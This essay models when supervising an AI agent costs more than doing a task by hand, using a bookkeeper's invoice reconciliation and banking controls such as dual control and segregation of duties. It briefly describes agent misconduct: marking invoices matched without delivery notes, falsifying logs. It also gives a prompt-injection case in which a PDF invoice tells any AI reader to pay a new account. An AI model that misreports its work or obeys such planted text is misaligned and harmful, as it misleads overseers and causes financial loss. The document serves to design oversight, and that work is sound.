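# When supervising an AI agent costs more than doing the task yourself

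## What supervising an AI agent involves and where its costs arise

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or accounting software, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Someone who hands a task to an agent saves the work of doing it but has to explain the task, monitor the agent, check the result and correct any errors. Some mistakes get past the check, and those cost money too. For some tasks, the supervision and the missed mistakes together cost more than doing the task alone. The question is which tasks those are and how to identify them in advance.

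Suppose a bookkeeper who earns $60 an hour takes an hour to reconcile forty supplier invoices. She compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, looks for the matching payment in the bank records, and follows up on any discrepancies. The own cost, H, is what it costs a person, in time or money, to do the task without the agent. Here H is $60. If she gives the job to an agent and spends more than an hour instructing it, checking its work and repairing errors, delegating costs more than doing the job herself, even without counting the agent's fee or the cost of any error she misses.

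Delegating saves H only if she would otherwise have done the work. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, an essay comparing AI agents with human delegates and outside suppliers, Spinellis (2026) warns that the agents' low price can tempt people to delegate tasks that were never worth doing. For such a task, the cost of delegating should be compared with the value of the result, which may be close to nothing.

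### The stages of a delegated task

The bookkeeper begins by telling the agent which suppliers and which month she means, where the documents are, and how small a discrepancy it may ignore. She also gives it access to the records it needs and, if she is careful, to nothing else. All of this is the specification cost, S. A less detailed specification lowers S but makes the later check harder. Clifford, the chief technology officer of a company that sells AI tools, points out in his essay *Agentics* that nobody can verify work without knowing what its author intended. If the bookkeeper never decided whether a $3 difference matters, she cannot say whether an agent that ignored one made a mistake.

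The agent then runs, and its computing costs M, the agent fee. Its output is right, or good enough to use, with probability q, the success rate. She does not know in advance which batches will be bad, so she has to check the good ones too.

Her review cost, R, covers checking both during and after the task. Checking gives her a detection rate, d, which is the probability that a checker notices an error that is there. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much effort to put into this check. They assume that zero effort finds no errors, and that each additional bit of effort finds fewer errors and costs more than the last. They reason that early checks pick up the obvious faults, while deeper ones require recomputing the result or calling in a specialist. The bookkeeper's case fits this well. A glance at the totals takes a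 minute and catches a gross mistake. Comparing all forty invoices with their delivery notes would catch nearly everything, but she would then have done the reconciliation herself, and R would be about equal to H.

The next cost is repair, which has no letter of its own because in the simplest case it equals H. Huang and colleagues assume that a worker who finds an error discards the agent's output and redoes the task. She pays for this only when the agent is wrong and she catches the error. If q is 0.9 and d is 0.8, the agent gets ten of a hundred batches wrong, and she catches eight of them and redoes each for $60. Often she could correct two lines and keep the rest, which is cheaper, but she then relies on the other thirty-eight lines of a batch she knows to be faulty.

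The remaining two batches contain escaped errors, meaning errors that pass the check. Each causes a loss, L. If the agent matched one payment to two invoices, L might be an unpaid supplier and a week of emails; if it cleared a duplicate invoice for payment, L is the whole amount. L has no fixed relation to the hour she saved. She or her employer bears the loss because, as Huang and colleagues put it, execution moves to the AI while responsibility stays with the human. Escaped errors can also make later work harder. Clifford uses the term "verification debt" for software that a team has shipped without checking, which makes every later change harder to check and gives the agent bad examples to copy. Similarly, a wrong opening balance in a ledger makes next month's reconciliation harder to check.

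Huang and colleagues count execution, verification and redoing, but have no separate term for specification (S). Leaving S out does little harm for a job that the bookkeeper repeats every month with the same instructions, but S may be the largest item in a one-off job.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

In banks, a maker prepares a transaction and a checker must approve it. This is one form of segregation of duties, the practice of ensuring that no one person authorises a transaction, records it and holds the assets. When the bookkeeper delegates her work to an agent, she goes from maker to checker. How much of her hour she gets back depends heavily on when she checks the agent's work.

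The bookkeeper can require the agent to wait for her approval before each action, such as a match or a payment. This is the only form of oversight that stops a bad action before it happens, but the time it takes grows with the number of actions. In an illustrative case from CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, a reviewer who earns $35 an hour and needs two minutes per approval costs $1.17 per action, or $5,850 a month for an agent that asks 5,000 times. At two minutes each, the bookkeeper's forty invoices would take her eighty minutes, twenty more than doing the job by hand. She would also have to stay within reach the whole time, and the agent could work no faster than she approved its actions.

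She can instead let the agent run and watch it, stepping in when something looks wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Continuous monitoring takes as long as the run itself. Periodic monitoring takes less time, but CloudZero notes of monitoring in general that damage continues until somebody looks. With event-triggered monitoring, she spends time only on alerts, but this works only if the errors that matter set off an alert.

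Continuous watching is already impractical for the heaviest users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a newsletter's account of OpenAI's figures, gives an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent running time per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Attention also fades when there is little to see. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, argues that a more reliable AI can weaken the economic incentive to oversee it, and that professional norms alone will not keep people alert to a system that rarely fails.

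The third form is review of the result. The bookkeeper waits until the agent has finished, then examines the reconciliation when it suits her. The main attraction is that she is free while the agent runs. R now depends on how easy the output is to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* places formal proofs and program code with a mathematical specification among the easiest outputs to check, because a machine can do it, and open-ended research among the hardest, because it needs either a delegate one already trusts or a lot of expensive human labour. Clifford also sorts tasks this way, comparing the effort of doing the work with the effort of verifying it. He would delegate freely where the work is long and the check short. He worries about tasks where both are long, because it is hard to resist the chance that an agent will get the task right in an hour, and the person who takes that chance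 then faces a difficult check knowing nothing about how the work was done.

Invoice matching is only partly easy to check. The totals must agree, which takes a minute to confirm, but they can agree even when individual matches are wrong. Review also comes too late for anything irreversible. A sensible bookkeeper would let the agent match invoices unattended, review the matches afterwards, and require approval before money leaves the account.

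A monitor, an AI model that checks an agent's actions or output, can take over part of any of these jobs. The computing it uses adds to M. R stays above zero because someone has to read the monitor's alerts and decide how to respond, and because a monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes.

### Error and misconduct

If the agent reads $1,580 as $1,850 and reports a discrepancy that does not exist, it has made an honest error. The output is wrong, but nothing in it hides the mistake. If the agent cannot find six delivery notes and marks the invoices as matched anyway, so that the report shows no problems, that is misconduct. Misconduct here means output that misstates what the agent did, or actions it did not have permission to take. The term does not assume anything about what an agent wants.

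Spinellis writes that human delegates may hide problems, work towards the measured target instead of the real one, or persist with a failing approach to avoid the consequences of admitting failure. This misconduct is familiar, and people have long practice at spotting evasion and inexperience in one another. He doubts that they are as well equipped to spot the fabricated evidence, subtly corrupted code or fluent reasoning from a false premise that an agent may produce.

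A check designed to catch honest errors can be nearly useless against misconduct, and vice versa. Honest errors don't depend on which invoices the bookkeeper checks, so opening ten of the forty at random gives her a rough idea of how many are wrong, and the agent's own log will help her trace the cause. The log is poor evidence against misconduct because the agent may have falsified it. She needs records the agent could not have written, such as the bank's statement or a call to the supplier, and she should not let the agent learn which invoices she tends to open. This takes longer, so for the same R she should expect a lower d against misconduct than against honest errors.

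### What agents can do in December 2026, and at what price

Agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Their ability is usually measured by time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent will complete with a given probability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November update that the leading models' time horizon is about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that, under human direction, complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

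Agents are much less reliable on the work people actually delegate. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI's agents finished without human help 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability the horizons people extrapolate from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. The 80% and 50% horizons measure different things, and a ratio based on extrapolation calls for some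 caution, but these findings all point in the same direction. A supervisor who takes q from a benchmark will probably set it too high for her own job.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. They add that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. But if the same rate applied to the bookkeeper's work, a run that costs her $4 now would cost about 31 cents in a year for the same quality, while fifteen minutes of her checking would still cost $15.

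This is why human attention is the main cost in most delegated office work, and why Huang and colleagues often set the agent's cost to zero. But in October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Dividing that by 46 hours of running time gives a little over $50 per agent hour, though this is a rough figure because it divides a median by an average. M is a real expense for people who always want the newest model and run several copies of it, because they do not get the 13-fold saving.

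Supervision could also take less attention if agents build the checks. Clifford says that adding automatic tests to one of his programs, including a nightly job that feeds it random inputs to provoke failures, took him about two extra hours. He could never have justified that much testing by hand. Still, he finds that the effort of verifying has not fallen nearly as fast as the effort of implementing, and has sometimes risen. He is one engineer with a product to sell, and his field has unusually many checks that a machine can run.

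### Where the numbers can come from

No single kind of evidence covers all seven quantities. Professional rules in accounting and banking record which checks institutions with long experience of loss have considered worthwhile, though seldom with a measured benefit. Formal models show how H, S, R, M, q, d and L combine, but the values have to come from elsewhere. Experiments can supply some of them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. Active human time is the right measure for this question, but everyone in the pilot had an AI, so it gives no value for H. It also reveals little about R, because a program's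 running time is so easy to read off.

Workplace records capture supervision as it really happens, but they don't show what caused what. For example, OpenAI's success rates rose while its researchers were also changing which tasks they delegated. Case reports of failures are the best guide to how an error escapes detection and how large L can be, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens because checks that work are rarely reported.

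## How accounting and banking separate duties and weigh the cost of a check

Long before AI agents, companies had to decide how much checking to pay for. Where money is involved, they usually rely on segregation of duties, in which different people authorise transactions, record them and have custody of the assets. They also have somebody reconcile the books by comparing the company's own records with an outside record such as a bank statement.

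### One payment and four duties

Suppose one of the bookkeeper's forty invoices is for $4,800 worth of office chairs. The office manager confirms that the company ordered the chairs and that they arrived, and authorises the payment. The bookkeeper records the invoice in the ledger. The treasurer, who has custody of the money because only she can move it out of the bank account, sends the supplier $4,800. At the end of the month, an accountant who took no part in these steps reconciles the ledger with the bank statement.

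If the treasurer sent money to herself, she could not write the ledger entry to explain it, and if the bookkeeper invented an invoice, he could not approve it. If one person takes on two of the four duties, some of these obstacles disappear.

| Duties one person holds | Fraud that becomes possible | Honest error that slips through more easily |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising and recording | Approves an invoice from an invented supplier and enters it as a normal expense; the treasurer sees complete paperwork and pays | Mistakes a quotation for an invoice, approves it and enters it as a debt |
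| Authorising and custody | Approves a payment to his own account and sends it | Forgets last week's payment, then approves and pays the invoice again |
| Recording and custody | Sends money to herself and records it as a payment to a real supplier | Types $8,400 once and uses it for both the ledger and the transfer, so the two agree |
| Authorising and reconciling | Approves a friend's padded invoices and raises no questions at month-end | Approves a duplicate invoice and finds nothing odd about the second payment |
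| Recording and reconciling | Hides a loss, or a colleague's theft, with an invented entry that makes the ledger match the bank | Misreads a figure when recording it and again when checking it |
| Custody and reconciling | Takes money and reports that ledger and statement agree | Pays the wrong supplier and checks the payment against her own faulty list |

Someone who can both move money and alter the record of it can commit fraud without an accomplice, which is how one trader could cause the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995. If the two duties are separated, a thief has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse and report it. A second person also has a chance to catch honest mistakes.

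Separating duties does not help if people ignore the separation. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, cites a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners on what contributed to fraud. The most common factor was a lack of internal controls, at 32%, followed by the override of existing controls, at 19%. The survey covers only detected frauds, so it cannot measure how many frauds the controls prevented.

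### Dual control in banks

Dual control, or the four-eyes principle, means that an action needs two people. Banks have good reason to apply it to wire transfers. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for examiners at the US deposit insurer, describes payments over the Federal Reserve's Fedwire service as immediate, final and irrevocable. A single payment can be as large as one cent under $1 billion.

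Suppose a customer emails her bank to ask for a $250,000 transfer. An employee may first call her on a number the bank already has, in case somebody else has taken over her email account. The maker then enters the payment, and the checker compares it with the request and approves it. FDIC examiners consider whether the bank sets dollar limits for the staff who enter and approve payments, and whether it has special procedures for new recipients. Afterwards, somebody reconciles the transfers with records from a different system.

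The employee who creates user accounts should not be able to send money. Otherwise he could create an account for a fictitious colleague, log in as both maker and checker, and approve his own payment. For a similar reason, examiners check that nobody authorized to send wires has more than one set of credentials.

A bank's insurer can require some of the bank's checks. Under another FDIC examination guide, examiners verify that call-backs meet any conditions in the bank's insurance bond. The insurer would bear part of the loss from an escaped error (L), so it has an interest in how much the bank spends on review (R).

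Joint custody extends dual control to physical assets. Two employees each hold one key or half of the combination to a vault, so neither can open it alone. This protects the cash only while both stay attentive. If one lends the other her key for convenience, the vault is back under single control.

Mandatory leave is an unusual check because it requires no checking for most of the year. In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, revised October 2025), the Federal Reserve expects employees in sensitive jobs such as trading and wire transfers to stay away for at least two consecutive weeks. It explains in its covering letter that most frauds and embezzlements need the continual presence of the wrongdoer. For example, a clerk who covers last month's theft with this month's receipts has to be at her desk when the next receipt arrives.

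An employee's absence works as a check only if another employee does the daily work and the absence lasts long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The bank must also cut off the absent employee's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out that person's instructions. The check costs little because most employees take holidays anyway. The main extra cost is having a second person who can do the job.

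### What the standards require

The best-known framework comes from COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting, auditing and finance associations. Its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013) has five components: control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Seventeen principles spell out these components, and COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies each principle to AI. The principles are broad. Principle 10, for instance, is that an organisation selects and develops control activities, but the organisation has to work out which ones its risks justify.

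GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, serves the same purpose for US federal agencies. It covers segregation of duties under its own Principle 10, on the design of control activities. The 2025 edition, in force since fiscal year 2026, prioritizes preventive controls, such as a checker's approval before a payment, over detective ones, such as a reconciliation afterwards.

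Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) makes the management of a public company assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and Section 404(b) has the company's independent auditor attest to that assessment. As maker and checker, management and the auditor examine the controls themselves rather than individual payments.

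*Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) allows authorities to license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. The rule doesn't require both of them to approve each decision.

### How the profession keeps checks affordable

The OCC's *Internal Control*, a handbook from the regulator of US national banks, describes the goal of these controls as reasonable assurance that records are accurate and financial reporting is reliable. This standard allows some errors to escape, because finding the last few would cost more than the errors themselves.

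Auditors also ignore errors that are too small to matter. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. A $40 mistake in the chair invoice is immaterial to a company with $50 million in revenue, though the same mistake on every invoice might be material. The bookkeeper made a similar decision when she told her agent which discrepancies were small enough to ignore.

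Sampling saves more. If two of the bookkeeper's forty invoices are wrong and she opens ten at random, she has a 44% chance of finding at least one error. With 4,000 invoices and the same 5% error rate, she has a 95% chance if she opens sixty, which is only six times as many invoices for a batch a hundred times larger. But finding an error only shows her that the batch has a problem, and nearly all of the 200 wrong invoices are still in it. Sampling therefore works well for exposing a faulty process but is unlikely to stop a single disastrous payment.

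Approval limits guard against disastrous payments by requiring a second check only for large amounts. Suppose a second approval takes five minutes and the approver earns $60 an hour, so each check costs $5. Suppose also that one payment in 200 is wrong, the approver catches 80% of the wrong ones, and the company loses the full amount of any that get through. The approval then saves an average of 0.4% of the payment, or $5 on a payment of $1,250. Below that amount, the check costs more than it saves. A thief who knows the limit can avoid the check by sending five payments of $1,200, so a firm also has to watch totals.

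Some firms have too few people to separate duties, so they use compensating controls, such as having the owner open the bank statement herself each month. In ten minutes she may spot a payee she has never heard of, though probably not a padded invoice from one she knows. An optional FDIC aid for examiners mentions dual approvals for banks short of staff. It also mentions insurance as a compensating control. Insurance doesn't change the number of errors, but it moves part of L to the insurer. The Federal Reserve suggests that smaller institutions might continuously rotate assignments instead of requiring leave.

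### The second check that small companies may skip

Every public company must do the management assessment, but the law exempts many from the auditor's attestation. According to GAO, as of June 2025 a company was exempt if the public held less than $75 million of its shares, or if the public held $75 million to $700 million and the company's revenue was below $100 million. "Emerging growth" companies, a category for newer issuers with revenue below $1.235 billion, were exempt for up to five years. An auditor still examines an exempt company's financial statements, but doesn't have to do the extra work of testing and reporting on its controls.

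That extra work is expensive, but auditors don't bill it separately because they charge one fee for the whole audit. GAO therefore looked at 98 companies that outgrew the exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay their auditor to start early, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. In a separate comparison that allowed for revenue, GAO found that non-exempt companies had 19% higher costs than exempt ones. The sample does not represent all US companies.

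Companies also pay for their own staff's time. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti in which companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 on internal compliance, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. One biotechnology company expected that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

Checking can also grow without any change in the rules. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the audit regulator's evolving requirements. The regulator's officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007.

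Small companies pay more for their size, though large ones pay more in total. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley takes toll on smaller firms* cites an earlier GAO report on the act's first years. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth over $1 billion. A check with a large fixed cost suits a large organisation better. Congress decided that the second check was not worth requiring below the exemption threshold.

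It is hard to tell whether Congress put the threshold in the right place, because the benefit of attestation is much harder to measure than the cost. Between 2014 and 2016, exempt companies other than emerging growth companies corrected material errors in their published accounts at a rate of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.7% for the smaller non-exempt companies. Attestation may still prevent errors despite these similar rates, because an auditor who tests controls may also uncover errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would raise the non-exempt rate. Emerging growth companies had a rate of 4.0%, but they are younger as well as exempt, so their age could also explain the higher rate.

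GAO also cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had given an adverse opinion on controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before, and a favourable opinion at the other 66%. As a detection rate, d, 34% is poor for a check that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. It is probably an underestimate, though, because errors that auditors catch before publication never lead to a restatement, so the study doesn't count them.

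A company that is exempt from a check may not keep all the money it saves by skipping it. Several studies in GAO's review found signs that investors demand a higher return from companies that disclose less.

### Dual control for AI

The European Union's AI Act applies the four-eyes principle to one use, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border guards are obvious users of these systems.

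The rule is not yet in force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this class of high-risk systems under the act as amended this year. The date is fixed, because the Council and Parliament rejected a plan to tie it to the availability of technical standards, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

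The word "separately" matters because the second confirmation adds little if the second person sees only that the first has agreed. Even two people who work apart may both trust the machine too much. The same article calls this tendency automation bias and says human overseers should keep it in mind.

COSO's 2026 guidance is closer to the bookkeeper's problem. It advises organisations on applying the 2013 framework, and KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes such guidance from the authoritative frameworks. COSO says organisations should treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence and have people check it in proportion to the risk. Whoever can change the AI's settings should not also approve its output. This is the bank administrator's rule applied to AI, since a person who controls an agent's instructions can also control what he is asked to approve.

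In one of COSO's examples, an agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry on its own only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and a sample of the results is then checked. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks. The threshold can creep down because each small reduction saves some review time immediately, while the errors it lets through turn up later or never.

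COSO also considers a company to be relying on the AI if a manager approves the agent's matches after looking only at the agent's output. Many human approvals would fall into this category. If the manager instead redoes all the matches or a sample of them, the company is not relying on the AI, and COSO accepts that it may need less evidence about the AI. R is small in the first case because the manager's approval adds almost no second check.

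Less of bank supervision can be applied directly to AI agents. The FDIC wrote its 2025 wire-transfer guide for human staff, with rules about individuals, credentials and terminated employees. To decide whether an agent with its own login counts as a second person, a bank would have to consider the purpose of the rule.

### How far an agent resembles a clerk

A clerk who steals may lose her job and go to prison, and knowing this deters her before anyone checks her work. An agent has no salary or career to lose. Its developer can retrain it or its user can switch it off, but it would be rash to count on either prospect to deter it the way dismissal deters a clerk. A check on an agent therefore has to justify its cost by the errors it catches. Deterrence still works on the people around the agent, which is a good reason to follow COSO's advice that every AI system have a named owner who answers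 for its results.

Approval limits also depend on clerks being slow. A clerk who can make forty payments a day of up to $1,000 each can lose at most $40,000 before the next morning's reconciliation. An agent that makes 5,000 such payments in that time can lose $5 million, so it needs a limit on its daily total as well as on each payment. The limit per payment may also have to fall. If the agent got one payment in 20 wrong, compared with one in 200 for the clerks, the payment size at which a $5 approval breaks even would drop from $1,250 to $125.

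The hardest trait to replace is that the checker is a different person. Two colleagues have different memories and habits, so they are unlikely to misread an invoice in the same way, but two copies of one AI model may well do so. Giving the copies separate logins satisfies the wording of the bank's credentials rule but defeats its purpose. COSO recommends comparing the outputs of "independent" models but doesn't say how different two models must be to count as independent. It also suggests comparing an AI's output with that of a conventional algorithm, which differs much more clearly from the AI.

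One of COSO's illustrative cases shows why it helps to check work with a different method. An AI system recorded expected expenses based on the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system missed the change and left out an expense. The accountants caught this at month-end by comparing actual figures with expected ones. A second copy of the system, with the same invoice history, would probably have made the same mistake, because it would have found no invoice and predicted none.

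Separating duties between identical agents still has some value, because agents with the same judgement can have different permissions. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction in a PDF invoice, telling any AI that reads it to pay a new account. If the agent that reads invoices has no access to the bank, it cannot make the payment. The agent with bank access should see only a list of approved suppliers and amounts, and never the PDF, because the hidden text may fool it too.

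Mandatory leave can also be adapted for AI agents, provided the stand-in is really different from the agent. For two weeks a year, a company could give the agent's work to a person or to another developer's model and look for discrepancies that surface. It would have to keep the stand-in from seeing the agent's saved notes and instructions, as a bank stops colleagues from following an absent trader's orders.

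Finally, AI agents make it cheaper to separate duties. A three-person firm cannot afford four clerks to handle one payment, which is why compensating controls exist. It can easily afford four agents with different permissions, because M, the agent fee, is small and falling. The ten minutes the owner spends reviewing the bank statement cost as much as before, and that review is still the only check in the firm that does not depend on an AI.

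## Models of the point at which delegation stops paying

The owner's check of the bank statement is worth ten minutes because it covers everything the firm paid out in a month. A check on one small job protects much less and can take longer than the job itself. Simple arithmetic gives the shortest job, the lowest agent success rate, and the highest stakes at which delegating is still worthwhile.

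### Counting only time

Assume for now that a mistake costs nothing beyond the time to redo the work. The bookkeeper's review finds every failure, and she then discards the agent's output and does the whole job by hand. Doing the job herself costs H. Delegating costs S + R + M every time, plus a further H when the agent fails, which happens with probability 1 − q. Delegating is therefore cheaper when

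S + R + M + (1 − q)H < H

or, rearranged,

q > (S + R + M) / H.

If instructions for the sixty-minute reconciliation take 5 minutes, review takes 15, and the fee is negligible, delegating saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than 33% of the time. For a 12-minute job with 3 minutes of instructions and 6 of review, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time. Delegating an 8-minute job with the same 3 minutes of instructions and 6 of review never saves time, even with a perfect agent, because supervising it would take her 9 minutes.

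Delegation works poorly for short jobs, because instructions and review don't shrink in proportion to the job, and for long jobs, because agents fail at them more often. Suppose review takes a fifth of the time the job takes by hand, instructions take five minutes, and the agent's success rate halves with every four hours of task length. Delegating then saves time on jobs between about six and a half minutes and nine hours. The assumed decline in success is probably too steep. In OpenAI's October figures, the success rate fell by only about a quarter when task length doubled, which would push the upper limit well past nine hours.

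Instead of redoing a failed job herself, the bookkeeper could send it back to the agent. If every attempt costs S + R + M and succeeds independently with probability q, she needs 1/q attempts on average. The expected total, (S + R + M)/q, is below H under the same condition as before. But an agent that failed because of a smudged delivery note will probably fail on it again, so retrying often costs more than this estimate.

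The threshold depends on how long repair takes. If she can fix a bad reconciliation in half the time it takes to do one, delegating the 60-minute job saves time at any success rate, since the worst case is 20 minutes of overhead and 30 of repair. The 12-minute job needs a success rate of 50% instead of 75%. If she has to reverse wrong ledger entries before starting again, and repair takes one and a half times as long as the job, the thresholds rise to 56% for the 60-minute job and 83% for the 12-minute job. Delegating the 8-minute job doesn't save time in any of these cases.

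### Adding the cost of mistakes

People make mistakes too. Let e be the probability that the bookkeeper gets the job wrong when she does it herself. Her own work then costs H + eL on average. Delegating costs

S + R + M + (1 − q)d(H + eL) + (1 − q)(1 − d)L.

The term with d covers the failures she catches. She redoes those jobs, at the usual cost and with the usual risk of a mistake. The last term covers the failures she misses, each of which costs L.

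Let H be $60 and S + R + M be $20. The agent is right 95% of the time and she is right 99%.

| Loss from an escaped error | Share of errors she catches | Average cost by hand | Average cost of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 80% | $110 | $74 |
| $50,000 | 80% | $560 | $542 |
| $50,000 | 60% | $560 | $1,037 |

The time she saves determines whether delegating pays at low stakes, but at high stakes the answer depends almost entirely on how often a wrong result gets out. When she catches 80% of the agent's errors, 1.04% of delegated jobs end in an escaped error, compared with 1% of the jobs she does herself, so delegating remains cheaper until L reaches about $94,000. If her attention slips and she catches only 60%, the rate for delegated jobs rises to 2.03% and delegating stops paying at about $3,700, roughly a twenty-fifth of the earlier break-even stake.

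If she caught at least 81% of the agent's errors, delegating would be cheaper at any stake, because the delegated work would be at least as accurate as her own. That threshold depends on her own error rate, e, which few people have measured. If she gets only one job in 200 wrong, she has to catch 90% of the agent's errors. Her detection rate is no easier to guess, and experiments on human checkers are a better source for it than her own confidence.

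The formula also uses the same L for her errors and the agent's. This favors the agent if it repeats one mistake across many batches before anybody notices.

### Reviewing everything, a sample or nothing

Reviewing a batch costs R even when it contains no errors. The statistician W. Edwards Deming addressed the same problem for factories deciding whether to inspect purchased parts on arrival. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a quality-control newsletter from SPC for Excel, explains the "all-or-none rule" from his book *Out of the Crisis*.

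Let p be the fraction of parts that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one part, and k2 the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. Inspecting a part costs k1 and saves p × k2 on average. If p is greater than k1/k2, a factory should inspect every part, and if p is smaller, it should inspect none. Inspecting half the parts yields half the gain or loss of inspecting them all, so one of the two extremes is always at least as good.

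In Deming's example, a television maker pays $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad circuit, so the break-even defect rate is 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits are bad, but the company tested all of them, wasting nearly $18 on every set of sixty circuits. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a missed mistake costs $500. One transaction in a thousand is wrong, which is twice the break-even rate, so the store should check them all.

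The rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product and that this test exposes every bad part. The bookkeeper has no such final test, and her own review misses some errors. Comparing the cost of delegating with and without review gives her version of the rule, which is to review everything when

1 − q > R / (d × [(1 − e)L − H]).

The term in square brackets is what she gains by catching an error. She avoids the loss, but she spends H redoing the job and may get it wrong herself. With R at $15, d at 80% and L at $5,000, she should review everything if the agent fails more than about 0.4% of the time. An agent that fails 5% of the time is far above that threshold. For that agent, review is worthwhile only when L is above about $440, so she could let it handle small accounts unreviewed.

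Auditors rely on sampling even though the rule seems to leave no place for it. They do so because, as SPC for Excel cautions, the rule requires a stable defect rate, and even a factory that has chosen "no inspection" must inspect enough parts to know that the rate is stable.

The bookkeeper's agent processes forty invoices a month. Checking one takes her thirty seconds, or $0.50 of her time, and a missed error costs $10, so the break-even error rate is 5%. In nine months out of ten, the agent gets 1% of the invoices wrong. In the tenth, a large supplier has changed its invoice layout and the agent gets 30% wrong. The average error rate is 3.9%, below break-even, so under the all-or-none rule she checks nothing, and missed errors cost an average of $15.60 a month. Checking everything would cost $20. If she checks five invoices, and checks the rest only when she finds an error, her average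 cost is about $9.50.

The sample is worth checking because the errors come in clusters, so checking five invoices gives some information about the other thirty-five. If the agent misread digits at random, at a steady and known rate, checking the sample would waste time.

### When the checker decides how hard to look

So far d has been a fixed number. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker chooses how much work to delegate, and d rises with the checking effort she chooses, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. One formula they use is

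d = 1 − exp(−αs),

where α measures how good a checker the worker is. If α is 2, half effort catches 63% of errors and full effort 86%. Workers also differ in how cheaply they can do the job by hand.

Each worker does what is best for herself, and this sorts workers into three regimes. Those who are fast at the job but poor at checking do the work by hand (the manual regime). Those who are slow by hand and poor at checking accept whatever the AI produces (pure delegation). Good checkers hand over the work and check it (verified delegation).

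Workers switch abruptly between delegating all their work and delegating none, for the same reason that Deming's factory inspects all its parts or none. At any given level of checking, each additional job a worker delegates changes her payoff by the same amount, so she delegates everything if that amount is positive and nothing if it is negative. A slight change in her skill or in the AI can turn a small loss into a small gain and so move her from one extreme to the other. Her employer would see no gradual decline in oversight beforehand. This result depends on the assumption that each job changes her payoff equally. When Huang and colleagues instead make each further increase in delegation more awkward than the last, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch becomes smoother.

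The model also shows how a better AI can make an employer worse off. In its main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of her effort. If the worker is very bad at checking the AI's work and the job takes her 1 unit of effort, delegating would save her that unit but lose her 1.4 units of expected value, so she does the job herself.

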